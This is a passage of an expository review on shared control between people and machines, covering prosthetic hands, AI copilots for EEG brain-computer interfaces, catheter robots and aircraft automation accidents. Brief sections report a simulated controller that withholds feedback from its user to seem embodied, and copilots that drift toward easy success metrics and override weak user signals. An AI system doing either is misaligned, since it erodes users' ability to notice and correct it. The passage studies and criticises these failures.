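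The experiments were short laboratory tests in which people mostly grasped, held and moved things. A reviewer pointed out that screwing on a bottle cap requires constant changes in finger position and force, and that a controller that draws the fingers towards any nearby surface might interfere. Trout and colleagues agreed that how well the controller would handle bottle caps and shoelaces remains an open question. They declined the same reviewer's suggestion to use the Box and Blocks Test because they considered their fragile-block task a harder version of it. That seems right, since scores on the standard test do not depend on grip force.

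### The machine's contribution as a hidden variable

Another reviewer asked whether the machine's contribution to a grasp, a "hidden" variable, would help people learn or get in their way, a problem that a better sensor would not solve. People normally use what they sense during one grasp to revise their internal model before the next. With shared control, the outcome depends on both the wearer's command and the machine's contribution, which the wearer does not directly perceive.

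The formulas show how shared control could make the hand harder to learn to use. Under the fixed blend with equal shares, a wearer who wants position 0.6 must command 0.7 if the machine's target is 0.5, but 0.9 if the target is 0.3. In the Utah hand, a contraction that would move a finger through a fifth of its range in free air moves it only a twentieth of that range once it has touched a small object, and even less with the exponential scaling. A wearer could probably learn to allow for this change if it always depended on something visible, such as the object's size. Learning would be harder if the change also depended on whether a fingertip detected the surface. When a cup slips, the wearer may not know whether the contraction was too weak or a sensor missed the cup, and may draw the wrong lesson.

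Trout and colleagues called this an excellent point but said they could not settle it. They suspected that the machine's help would not impede learning, because people pick up motor skills more easily when their mental load is low, but they added to the paper that it might. They also compared the first and last blocks of trials in each task. People became significantly better at moving the fragile block when they used muscle signals alone, while their performance with shared control did not change.

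This comparison may mean that shared control works so well from the start that little is left to learn, or that it holds learning back. Either way, its advantage on that task could shrink with practice. The participants with intact limbs had never used a prosthesis and had at most a minute to practise before each block, while the amputees had up to 15 minutes. The researchers call for a long trial at home, which would show whether experienced wearers still benefit.

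The researchers answered another objection, about what happens when the sensors fail, by saying that the wearer always remains in control of the hand and can correct any error, so the sensors and the machine's estimates need not be perfect. Yet the paper also states that neither the human nor the machine is ever entirely in control. Both statements can be true if they use "control" in different senses. The wearer can still move a finger to any position, but does not alone determine how far a given muscle contraction will move it.

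Being able to correct an error also helps little if the wearer doesn't notice it, and the wearer of the Utah hand can't feel what the hand touches. Trout and colleagues discuss a wearer who surrounds an object with the fingers but doesn't want to grasp it. The machine would close the fingers anyway, and the wearer would have to spend effort holding them open. They consider this rare. They also accept that the machine's estimate could in theory be so wrong that the wearer could not complete a task, though they saw no such case. They did not deliberately feed the controller false readings to test how well people coped.

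### Switching control instead of blending it

In Göttingen, Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses*, had ten able-bodied people reach for objects with a prosthetic hand that could turn and bend its own wrist. The participants believed the system was intelligent, but it relied on motion-capture cameras and on object positions the researchers had entered beforehand. The researchers could therefore make the hand perform almost perfectly or make mistakes.

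They compared three ways of combining the person's commands with the automatic ones:

- In the sequential scheme, any command from the person switched the automation off, and it resumed 1.5 seconds after the last command.
- In the simultaneous scheme, the automation worked only while the person was controlling one movement, and took care of the others.
- In the continuous scheme, the automation ran all the time but gave up whichever movement the person was controlling.

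When the automation was accurate, people finished faster and gave fewer commands under all three schemes than under manual control, though the simultaneous scheme performed worst of the three. The researchers then introduced systematic errors without telling the participants, so that the automation aimed for something other than what the person wanted. Performance dropped substantially, to below the level of manual control, though it dropped least under the sequential scheme.

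The result does not carry over directly to the Utah hand. The Göttingen automation positioned a wrist and did not regulate grip. Even in its continuous scheme, either the person or the machine controlled each joint at any moment, whereas the Utah hand combines both commands in the same finger. But the result undermines the assumption that a person who is free to correct the machine will be no worse off when it errs. When the Göttingen automation erred, participants could overrule it on any joint and still did worse than with no help. Errors did less damage in the sequential scheme, perhaps because a single command stopped all the automatic movement.

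A clean handover also makes it easier to tell the wearer who is in control. Thomas, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use*, built such a handover into a motorised hook at Johns Hopkins University. The wearer begins in manual mode and feels the grip force as a vibration on the upper arm. Once they have lifted an object for a second without breaking or dropping it, the controller stores the average grip force they used. The vibration then stops and a blue light comes on. After that, a brief muscle contraction makes the hook close by itself until its grip is within 5% of the stored force.

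The wearer can cancel an automatic grasp with an opening command, or press a button to return to manual mode. If the object breaks or slips, the controller switches itself off, the light goes out and a pulsed vibration signals the change. This arrangement deals with the problem that made the fixed blend fail, because the machine does not have to estimate how hard the person wants to squeeze when the person has just demonstrated it.

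Thirty people without amputations, in three groups of ten, tried to lift a brittle object for three seconds at a time. One group used an ordinary motorised hook, another used the hook with vibration, and the third used the full system.

| Group | Attempts | Successful lifts | Breaks | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hook | 531 | 190 (36%) | 81 | 8 |
| Hook with vibration | 522 | 208 (40%) | 72 | 10 |
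| Vibration and automatic grip | 433 | 257 (59%) | 31 | 5 |

The remaining attempts failed for other reasons, such as the person putting the object down too soon. Vibration alone improved people's odds of using a safe grip force but did not significantly improve their odds of a successful lift. The full system improved both. Thomas and colleagues also estimated mental effort from blood oxygenation in the front of the brain. The full system scored better than the ordinary hook on a measure that combined effort with the number of lifts, but effort alone did not differ significantly between the two.

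No group had the automatic grip without vibration, so the experiment cannot show how much the touch feedback contributed. It may have helped people find a good grip force initially. The group with the full system made about a quarter of its attempts in manual mode, where the vibration was on. The force readings came from a sensor inside the object, and ordinary cups don't have one. The controller would also apply the stored force to the next object, whether or not it was suitable. Thomas and colleagues list recognizing different objects as future work.

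### When help arrives and how it feels

Neither switching nor blending settles when the machine should act. A prosthetic hand can detect a slip and tighten its grip before its wearer reacts, which is good for the object but may leave the wearer feeling like a bystander. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) measured both effects at Berkeley in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*.

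Twenty people without limb differences wore a shoulder harness connected by a cable to a motor. By moving the shoulder they closed a virtual gripper on a screen, and the motor pulled on the cable to convey the grip force, as the cable of a body-powered prosthesis does. They held a virtual object gently until the floor beneath it disappeared, then tried to stop its fall as quickly as possible. After a set delay, the machine closed the gripper too. The gap between the gripper's fingers at time $t$ after the start of the slip was

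$$x_o(t) = x_{o,0} - K_p\,x_i(t) - A(t),$$

where $x_{o,0}$ is the starting gap, $x_i$ the movement of the cable, $K_p$ a constant that converts it into finger movement, and $A$ the machine's assistance. The assistance began after a delay $t_d$, rose steadily for a time $t_r$ of 200 milliseconds and then stayed at its maximum $M$ of 8 mm:

$$A(t)=\begin{cases}0, & t<t_d\\[2pt] \dfrac{M}{t_r}\,(t-t_d), & t_d\le t<t_d+t_r\\[4pt] M, & t\ge t_d+t_r .\end{cases}$$

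Because the two contributions add up, a person could cancel some or all of the assistance by relaxing the shoulder. Davis and colleagues tested delays from 0 to 600 milliseconds in steps of 100, and a setting with no assistance. After 20 trials with each setting, participants answered questions about their sense of agency.

People working alone took a median of 380 milliseconds to react. Immediate assistance shortened the fall by an average of 25 cm, but the benefit fell to 2.5 cm at a delay of 500 milliseconds and disappeared at 600. Participants' sense of agency, by contrast, was low when the machine acted at once. Among the assisted settings it was highest at 400 and 500 milliseconds, close to people's own reaction time, though still lower than when they worked alone. Some participants found the task much easier with the earliest help, while others disliked the lack of control. Participants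 described help at 400 or 500 milliseconds as natural and synchronous.

Davis and colleagues conclude that help timed to the user's reaction is a promising compromise, but at 500 milliseconds the user gets about a tenth of the benefit of immediate help. To save a full glass, most people would presumably accept some loss of agency. The virtual object also could not break. By the simulation's stiffness value, 8 mm of closing adds 40 N to the grip of someone who holds still, when 7 N was enough to stop the fall. A real hand that did this might stop a paper cup from falling but crush it.

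The same experiment bears on whether a feeling of control is evidence of control. In every assisted setting, the machine added the same 8 mm and participants had the same power to counteract it. Only the timing differed, and the ratings changed with it. The ratings partly reflected a real difference, since with immediate help the machine did most of the work before the person had begun. But when help came after the person's own reaction, ratings tended to fall again even though the person had done more of the work, a marginally significant trend ($p = 0.061$). Participants also wrongly believed that help at 600 milliseconds improved their performance.

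A few participants rated their agency highly at the well-timed settings and noticed no assistance, perhaps because they took the machine's movements for their own. Davis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this may have been common. In one, Kasahara and colleagues used electrical muscle stimulation to speed up people's taps. When the stimulation came close to a person's natural reaction time, people reacted faster without a significant loss of agency. In another, by Inoue and colleagues, participants took credit for an improvement that came from the computer, even though they knew it was helping. They had no direct physical sensation of what the computer was doing. At Berkeley, the cable transmitted the machine's movements to the shoulder, and most people noticed them.

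Feedback therefore seems to protect people from this mistake, and the wearer of a motorised hand has little of it. If the hand tightens its grip at about the moment the wearer meant to, the wearer may well feel in control, even if their command contributed nothing. This matters most for learning, because someone who credits their own muscle contraction with a good grip will expect the same contraction to work when a sensor fails. A wearer can have a high agency score and still make this mistake. Introducing deliberate errors, as Mouchoux and colleagues did, is a better test because it shows whether people can notice and correct a wrong movement.

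A further risk is that a controller designed to make a device feel like part of the user's body could do so by withholding feedback. Falcone (2026) simulated such a controller in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*. One version's only goal was to reduce signs of a mismatch between what the user expects and what the user senses. It withheld feedback, since a user who senses less also notices fewer mismatches. The users were synthetic, so the result is about the controller's goal, not how people behave. Falcone's preferred version also had task success as a goal, and a fixed lower limit prevented it from reducing feedback too far.

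## AI copilots for brain-computer interfaces and catheter robots

The wearer of the Utah hand commands it with forearm muscles, which give a fairly clear signal. Some people with paralysis cannot use their muscles this way and need a brain-computer interface, which reads commands from brain activity. Electrodes implanted in the brain have let people steer robotic arms, but they require neurosurgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) needs only a cap of electrodes on the scalp, but its signal is so noisy that steering with it is slow and sometimes too frustrating to be worth using.

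*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee et al., 2024) proposes making up for the poor signal with software that infers what the user wants. Most movements have a goal, and the possible goals are often few. Someone who has just typed a search query, for example, probably wants the search button. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, Sangjoon Lee, one of the engineers, lists four kinds of evidence their copilot uses. The history of control and the decoder's current output come from the user. The other two are the dynamics of the task and the surroundings, such as a video feed of the robotic arm.

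### How the UCLA system works

The group, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), published its results in Nature Machine Intelligence in September 2025. Three of the four participants had no paralysis and steered by moving their hands and feet. The fourth, who was paralysed from the waist down, tried to move his left leg to go left, his right leg to go right and both legs to go up. He kept still to go down.

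A neural network extracts features from the latest second of EEG, and a Kalman filter converts them into a cursor velocity 20 times a second. Because brain signals drift from day to day, the researchers kept updating the filter. They also had to keep the decoder from relying on eye movements, which show up in EEG. People look where they want the cursor to go, so a decoder that picked up their gaze would seem to decode their intentions very well. To prevent this, a training task might show the words "left leg" at the upper right of the screen and move the cursor there if the participant attempted the left-leg movement. Gaze no longer predicted the command, so the network learned to ignore gaze.

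The cursor copilot is a second neural network. It receives the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, and nobody tells it which target the person has been asked to reach. It gives each of the nine possible targets a "charge" between 0 and 1, and the targets pull on the cursor much as electric charges attract. The pulls add up to a copilot velocity, which the system combines with the user's:

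$$v = 0.6\,v_{\text{user}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{copilot}} .$$

The user's larger weight does not guarantee that the user prevails, because the outcome also depends on how strong the pull is.

The copilot learned by trial and error with a simulated user, earning a reward whenever the cursor moved closer to the right target. The simulated user was slow to change direction and often veered off course, but its target stayed the same throughout each attempt, so the copilot had no practice with people who change their minds partway through.

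In the main test, participants had 24 seconds to move the cursor to a target 2.3 cm wide and hold it there for half a second. The copilot raised the rate of hits 3.9-fold for the participant with paralysis and 2.1-fold for the others, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The preprint had given slightly higher figures. Most of the gain came after the cursor first touched the target. The median time people then spent settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, but they did not reach it significantly sooner.

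### When the copilot guesses wrong

The cursor settles readily on the right target, but it might also settle on a wrong one. The user can see this happen and steer away, but can't correct it any other way. None of the four commands means "stop" or "not that one", and for the participant with paralysis even keeping still was a command. The methods describe no display of the copilot's current guess, so the user has to infer it from how the cursor drifts.

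Lee and colleagues did not measure how often the copilot guessed wrong, or how long people took to overcome a wrong guess. They write that it inferred the goal correctly in every successful trial, since otherwise the person would never have reached the right target. This is true by definition, and it implies that a user cannot succeed if the copilot persists in a wrong guess. The test was also lenient, because only the requested target counted and resting the cursor on a wrong one only delayed the person. On a real screen, resting on the wrong item for half a second might delete a file.

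The robotic arm offers better evidence because a wrong guess has a visible result. The user steers the arm over a table while watching it through an overhead camera. Software locates the blocks and the crosses where they belong. When the arm comes within 2.54 cm of a block, the copilot makes it pick the block up, and it puts a block down in the same way near a cross. Without the copilot, the user had to hover near a spot for four seconds to trigger either action. The copilot infers intent from distance, so an arm that passes over one block on its way to another will pick up the wrong one.

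The participants first moved one block at a time, with and without the copilot, and a wrong pick or placement counted as a failure. According to the supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, the participant with paralysis succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it, while the other three together went from 25 of 80 to 63 of 80.

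In a second task, participants had to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order, this time always with the copilot. They could put back a block they had picked up by mistake and move a misplaced block to its proper cross. Over seven sequences, the participant with paralysis placed 93% of the blocks correctly, with a median time of about six and a half minutes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says he could not complete the arm task without AI, but the researchers report unaided attempts only at the simpler, one-block version.

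The gap between 10 successes in 32 and 93% of blocks suggests that the chance to repair mistakes mattered a great deal, but the two tasks differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much. Repair was also slow, because the arm would not start another pick or placement for five seconds after each one, and returning a block took a further placement. That is acceptable with wooden blocks, but some actions, such as pouring a cup of coffee, cannot be undone.

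The researchers logged three cases in which the copilot's inference of the user's intention clearly interfered with the task. In four of the seven sequences, the arm acted only if the nearby block or cross also scored highest on a formula that took the direction of movement into account. The arm twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached, and once passed over the correct block and picked up another. The supplement lists time differences of 5.3 to 18.4 seconds for these cases. The formula was meant to respect the user's direction but made things worse, probably because the decoded direction was itself unreliable.

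### Weak signals and strong expectations

When the user's signal is weaker, any copilot that combines it with its own expectations becomes more necessary but also harder for the user to correct. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift an expectation, describes this problem precisely.

Suppose a screen has two buttons, Search and Close. From the context, the copilot expects the user to want Search with a probability of 0.9. The user actually wants Close. The decoder is weak and points to the button the user wants only 60% of the time. This time it points to Close, as it should. The probability that the user wants Close is now

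$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 0.14 .$$

The copilot still assigns Search a probability of 86%. If the decoder were right 95% of the time, the same calculation would give 68% for Close, and a single reading would override the copilot's prior.

The user with the weak signal can keep trying. Each reading that points to Close multiplies the odds of Close by 1.5, and each that points to Search divides them by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, so readings for Close must outnumber readings for Search by six before Close becomes the more likely choice. With a decoder that is right 60% of the time, that lead grows by one every five readings on average, so the user needs about 30 readings. If each independent reading takes a second, this takes half a minute, and the copilot will have pressed Search long before then.

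This example involves no malfunction. If the user really wants Search nine times in ten, a copilot that acts on the first reading will be right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the decoder alone. But it will choose Search whatever the reading is, so the success rate for Close falls from 60% to zero and the user no longer has any influence on the result.

This cannot explain the UCLA cursor results, because participants had to reach eight different outer targets and a copilot that ignored their input would usually have been wrong. The danger arises in everyday use, where some choices are much more common than others and a copilot could often guess correctly without the user's input.

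The UCLA tests also did not include the people for whom the problem would be worst. The researchers tried two more people with paraplegia for a day each but did not continue, because neither produced a clear enough signal from attempted leg movements. They also excluded a day on which the participant with paralysis had strong phantom pain and they could not train a good decoder. These choices make sense in a study of whether copilots can work at all, but they leave open how much influence a user with an even weaker signal would have.

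### Neuroadaptive overfitting

The gap between a rising score and a shrinking influence may widen if the copilot keeps learning from its user. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this failure "neuroadaptive overfitting". In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it matches the quirks of its training data instead of the pattern behind them. Here the system adapts to signs of success that are easy to measure, such as low effort or quick acceptance, and drifts away from what the user wants in the longer run. Nagarajan writes the condition as

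$$\Delta P_{\text{proximal}} > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \Delta G_{\text{durable}} < 0 ,$$

where $P$ is the immediate performance score and $G$ a goal that the researchers have fixed in advance, such as the user's control over the movement.

The definition also requires the copilot's behaviour to change over repeated use. If a copilot helps too much but never changes, the problem is only "over-assistance". The two-button example therefore does not meet the definition. The UCLA cursor copilot does not seem to meet it either, because the UCLA group trained it once and afterwards adapted only the decoder.

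The two-button copilot would qualify if it counted every unopposed choice as agreement, even when the user could not object in time. Suppose it pressed Search repeatedly under these conditions and, over some weeks, raised the probability it assigned to Search in advance from 0.9 to 0.99. A user who wanted Close would then need a lead of 12 readings instead of six, which would take about 60 readings on average.

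As a remedy, Nagarajan proposes a supervisory layer that controls how freely the copilot may act. When the user's intention is clear and little is at stake, the copilot acts at once. Under moderate uncertainty, it offers ranked alternatives or requests a light confirmation. When a mistake could do harm, it requests explicit confirmation, does nothing or returns control to the user. This would help the user who wants Close only if the confirmation came through a clearer channel than the original command, because a "no" decoded with 60% accuracy is hardly more reliable than the first signal.

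All this is a proposal. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* is a perspective article with no experiment, and it does not show that neuroadaptive overfitting has happened to anyone. It does suggest how to look for it:

- Researchers could keep the decoded brain signals the same and change only the assistance, from none, to a copilot that completes actions, to one that also takes uncertainty into account.
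- They could increase the assistance step by step and look for the point where the score still rises but the user's control does not.
- They could reduce or withdraw the assistance after long use and see what the person can still do.
- They could record how often users override the copilot, how long a correction takes, and whether users endorse the result as their own.

The first test is hard to run because a live user reacts to what the cursor does, so replaying recorded brain signals through several copilots cannot show whether the person would have resisted. A lack of overrides is also ambiguous, since the user may be content with the copilot or unable to override it. The Berkeley grip experiment showed that users' ratings of control are weak evidence too. The time a correction takes is probably the most informative measure on the list, particularly if researchers deliberately make the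 copilot guess wrong.

### Six ways to share a guidewire

Clinicians who steer a medical robot by hand can give much clearer commands than an EEG user. To treat some strokes, a specialist threads a thin wire and tubes through the arteries to the brain and removes the clot. The specialist can steer the wire only by pushing, pulling or twisting it from the end outside the body. Few people can do this procedure, and a robot might one day let them treat patients in distant hospitals.

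Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, tested how such a robot should share control. The 13 participants were ten specialists in this field, one trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. They watched X-ray video while guiding a wire from the arch of the aorta into one of two neck arteries, inside a 3D-printed copy of a real patient's vessels. They had up to four minutes per attempt.

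The AI learned the task entirely in simulation. It received the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, the location of the target and its own recent actions, but no map of the vessels. It succeeded in 81% of attempts in simulation and 23% in the physical model, where small control and tracking errors could build up over the long route.

| Mode | Who twists the wire | Who advances it | Success | Median rank |
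|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Clinician | Clinician | 100% | 1 |
| Robot, no AI | Clinician | Clinician | 95% | 3 |
| AI advice on screen | Clinician | Clinician | 92–97% | 4 |
| AI advances | Clinician | AI | 38% | 6 |
| AI twists | AI | Clinician | 92–97% | 4 |
| Delegation, preset section | AI in that section | AI in that section | 92% | 3 (both delegation modes together) |
| Delegation, clinician chooses when | AI while a button is held | AI while a button is held | 97% | 3 (both delegation modes together) |
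| AI alone | AI | AI | 23% | not ranked |

More autonomy did not consistently help. Participants did best when they moved the wire by hand, taking a median of 29.5 seconds, compared with 64.4 seconds for the robot without AI and 72.2 seconds for the two delegation modes. They always did the manual attempts last, so practice on the same vessels may have shortened those times, though most of them also do this by hand for a living. Participants reported that the robot responded with a delay and gave them less sense of touch.

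Fischer and colleagues emphasise that people and AI together succeeded about four times as often as the AI alone. This shows how well clinicians can compensate for a poor AI navigator, but not that the AI helped them, because the same people did about as well using the robot without AI. They succeeded in 97% of attempts when they could choose to delegate to the AI and 95% without it, a difference of about one attempt. The researchers also found no significant difference in time or errors between the plain robot and any of the shared modes.

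The most revealing comparison is between the two modes in which the clinician and the AI each controlled one of the wire's movements. The same AI worked with the same people in both. When the clinician advanced the wire and the AI twisted it, at least 92% of attempts succeeded. When they swapped roles, 38% did. The AI would push forward before the clinician had finished turning the tip, trapping the wire in the wrong branch, and a clinician who could only twist the wire couldn't stop it or pull it back. When clinicians controlled the advance, they could slow down before a fork if they were unsure and wait until the tip pointed the right way.

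The advice mode gave clinicians extra information and left them in full control, but it was not popular. Dials beside the X-ray picture showed which way the AI would move the wire and how far. Because the AI makes many small back-and-forth movements before it advances, the advice changed rapidly and seemed erratic. Participants had to follow it while watching the X-ray and steering. Four of the eleven clinicians surveyed ranked this mode last, though one ranked it first. Fischer and colleagues suggest instead showing where the AI plans to take the wire, with a cue at the wire's tip. This is closer to what Norman wanted from an autopilot, a remark like one a colleague would make.

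Participants rated workload lowest in the delegation modes and highest when the AI advanced the wire, but no difference between any two modes remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Choosing when to delegate

Eight of the eleven clinicians ranked manual control first. Delegation ranked highest among the modes that used AI, though two clinicians ranked it first and one ranked it last. The ranking did not distinguish between delegation with a preset section and delegation in which the clinician chose, so the finding that clinicians favoured choosing for themselves comes from their written comments.

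Participants held down the button most often at the start of the route, and sometimes at a difficult fork after failing to get past it themselves. They often let go where the AI had entered the wrong artery. Even so, the AI sometimes left the wire in an awkward position, and they had to recover it. A single session could not show whether clinicians who delegate for years would keep the skill to take over.

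People may want control even when it makes performance worse. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work on brain-controlled robots in which users preferred to have more control, even though a high degree of autonomy could outperform direct control. In the catheter study, by contrast, clinicians preferred the method that worked best, so their ranking may reflect good judgement of performance as much as a wish for control.

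Letting clinicians choose when to delegate works because releasing a button is fast and almost impossible to misread. An EEG user has no such button unless designers provide an equivalent through another channel, such as eye movement. In *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, people with and without paralysis of all four limbs used brain signals to start closing a motorised hand brace and a short sideways eye movement to stop it. A stop had to happen within two seconds to count as safe.

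Another candidate is the brain's response to a mistake. *Feel Your Reach* reports that software can detect this response continuously while a person controls a robot, and that a detector trained on people without disabilities could be transferred to people with spinal cord injuries. A copilot could then reduce its assistance without waiting for a deliberate command. The person would still have to notice the mistake first, and the detector would have to pick out the response from the same noisy EEG that made the copilot necessary.

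## Aircraft accidents in which crews could not see or overrule the automation

Airline pilots can correct a machine far more reliably than someone who steers with an EEG cap. They have a control column or stick, a button that disconnects the autopilot, and instruments that show most of what the aircraft is doing. Even so, crews have lost control of aircraft whose controls worked. On China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, the autopilot counteracted a growing imbalance, which kept the crew from noticing it until the autopilot could no longer compensate. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the stall warning stopped as the stall got worse and started again when a pilot lowered the nose. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, an automatic system kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had corrected it.

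### China Airlines 006 and the hidden imbalance

Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle. An aircraft with more thrust on the left than on the right turns and rolls to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, the surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. The 747's autopilot did not use the rudder. It could only counter the roll by turning the control wheel left, by at most about 23 degrees.

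The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed. The engine failed to accelerate at about 10:11:10 and lost all power at about 10:12:42.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
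| 10:13:58 | close to the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute the wheel kept moving left while the bank hardly changed. The captain's attitude display, which shows the aircraft's tilt, indicated a slight lean away from the dead engine. By 10:14 the heading had drifted only about 4 degrees.

A simplified formula shows why there was so little to see. Let $d$ be the wheel angle needed to keep the aircraft level. The autopilot supplied as much of it as it could, so the part that reached the instruments was

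$$e = \max(0,\; d - 22.9^\circ).$$

At $d = 20^\circ$ the visible error is zero, although the autopilot has used 87% of its capacity. The falling airspeed made the wheel less effective, so $d$ kept rising.

The crew knew that the engine had failed, but they overlooked the control wheel, which the captain did not regularly check and was not holding. The NTSB points out that if he had been flying manually, he would have had to make the growing correction himself and would probably have noticed it.

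The captain was watching the airspeed instead. He tried to lower the nose through the autopilot, and when that was too slow he disconnected it, at 10:14:50. Within about four seconds the wheel had returned to the centre, removing what was left of the autopilot's correction. The aircraft fell into cloud. The captain saw his attitude display spin and found that the other two agreed with it, but the crew concluded that the displays had failed. The recorder shows that someone then turned the wheel up to 59 degrees to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling. The 747 rolled all the way over and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. The dive tore off parts of the tail and seriously injured two people.

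Norman writes that by the time the autopilot reached its limit, the crew had too little time to work out the cause and act on it. The NTSB counted more than three minutes from the loss of thrust and judged that more than enough, noting that the same engine had lost power on two earlier flights without further trouble. Norman and the NTSB start counting at different moments. The captain disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine failed to pick up, and 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit. For the first 15 of those 67 seconds, the aircraft was still rolling back to level.

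The investigators had good reason to hold the captain responsible. He could have used the rudder at any point but did not. His training manual told him to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The investigators considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taiwan, but thought he had been alert to the situation. They concluded that the probable cause was his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed.

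But they also wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and they did not recommend changing it. That seems strange, because a light that came on at 15 degrees of wheel would have warned the captain while the aircraft was still level.

Norman's other example of a masked fault ended well. An aircraft at 35,000 feet was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot held up the heavier wing without alerting the crew. The second officer mentioned that a fuel gauge was dropping when it should not, which prompted the captain to look around the cockpit and notice that the wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft, which was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, began to roll.

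Norman later took part in an informal replay of this incident in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. This single informal trial is weak evidence against the idea that crews only need to watch more carefully. Norman thought any competent programmer could write an alert for excessive wheel deflection, but he doubted that anyone could write one for the next fault, which would show up in some other system.

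### Air France 447 and the warning that reversed

At 2:10:05 on 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disconnected with a loud alarm. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

A pilot flies the A330 with a small sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation the computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Lift then falls, drag rises, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Because the airspeed readings were inconsistent, the computers had switched to a reduced mode, "alternate law", which lacks this stall protection.

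According to the final report published in July 2012 by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the accident began with false airspeed readings that lasted about a minute at most. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. From 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while he mostly kept pulling. Soon the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the ocean at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

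The crew could not see the angle of attack on a display or feel it through the stick. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed decay has to pull increasingly hard to hold altitude, which is a useful sign that a stall is near. The A330 in alternate law holds its flight path without that pull, and with too little thrust it can slow into a stall while nobody touches the stick. The BEA thinks this may have helped keep the pilot from recognising the stall.

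The computers had also detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The screen instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It displayed a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

#### What the other pilot could see

The two sidesticks of an A330 are on the outer sides of the cockpit, and moving one does not move the other. In a Boeing with linked control columns, the second copilot's column would have moved back when the other pilot pulled. The BEA says only that one pilot cannot easily observe what the other does with the stick, and that darkness and cloud made it harder to judge the aircraft's attitude.

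This second copilot did notice the climb on the instruments and told his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat. He probably took this to mean the problem was under control and went back to looking for the fault, but the aircraft was still climbing. At 2:11:37 he announced that he was taking the controls, but his colleague took them back almost immediately without saying anything.

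The investigators did not list the unlinked sticks as a cause, although popular accounts often focus on them. They did list the late recognition of the wrong flight path. A linked stick would have shown the second copilot that his colleague was causing the climb and was still pulling back. It is hard to say whether he would have acted differently, because he already knew that the aircraft was climbing and had told his colleague to stop the climb.

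#### How the right correction brought the warning back

The stall warning depended on two conditions. The angle of attack, $\alpha$, had to exceed a threshold $\alpha_w$, and the measured airspeed, $v$, had to be at least 60 knots on at least one of the three systems:

$$\text{warning sounds if}\quad \alpha > \alpha_w \ \text{ and }\ v \ge 60 \text{ knots}.$$

The speed condition was there to prevent false alarms, since the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading. But in the fully developed stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped.

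From then on the pilot's actions had the following effects:

1. With the nose held up, the measured speed stayed below 60 knots and the cockpit was free of the stall warning, although the aircraft was deeply stalled.
2. When he lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speed rose. The sensor readings became valid again, so the warning started.
3. When he pulled back, the speed reading dropped and the warning stopped.

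The BEA found that he responded to the returning warning with a nose-up input at least twice. The feedback from his own actions was the opposite of the truth. The continuous warning had begun at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees, and after the stall developed, every valid reading was 35 degrees or more. To silence the warning properly, he would have had to keep lowering the nose until the angle of attack had fallen by about 30 degrees, with the warning sounding throughout.

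This reversal did not cause the stall, and it may not have decided the outcome. The investigators judged that by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The 54 seconds before the warning first fell silent mattered more. The warning worked as designed during that time, but neither copilot ever mentioned it.

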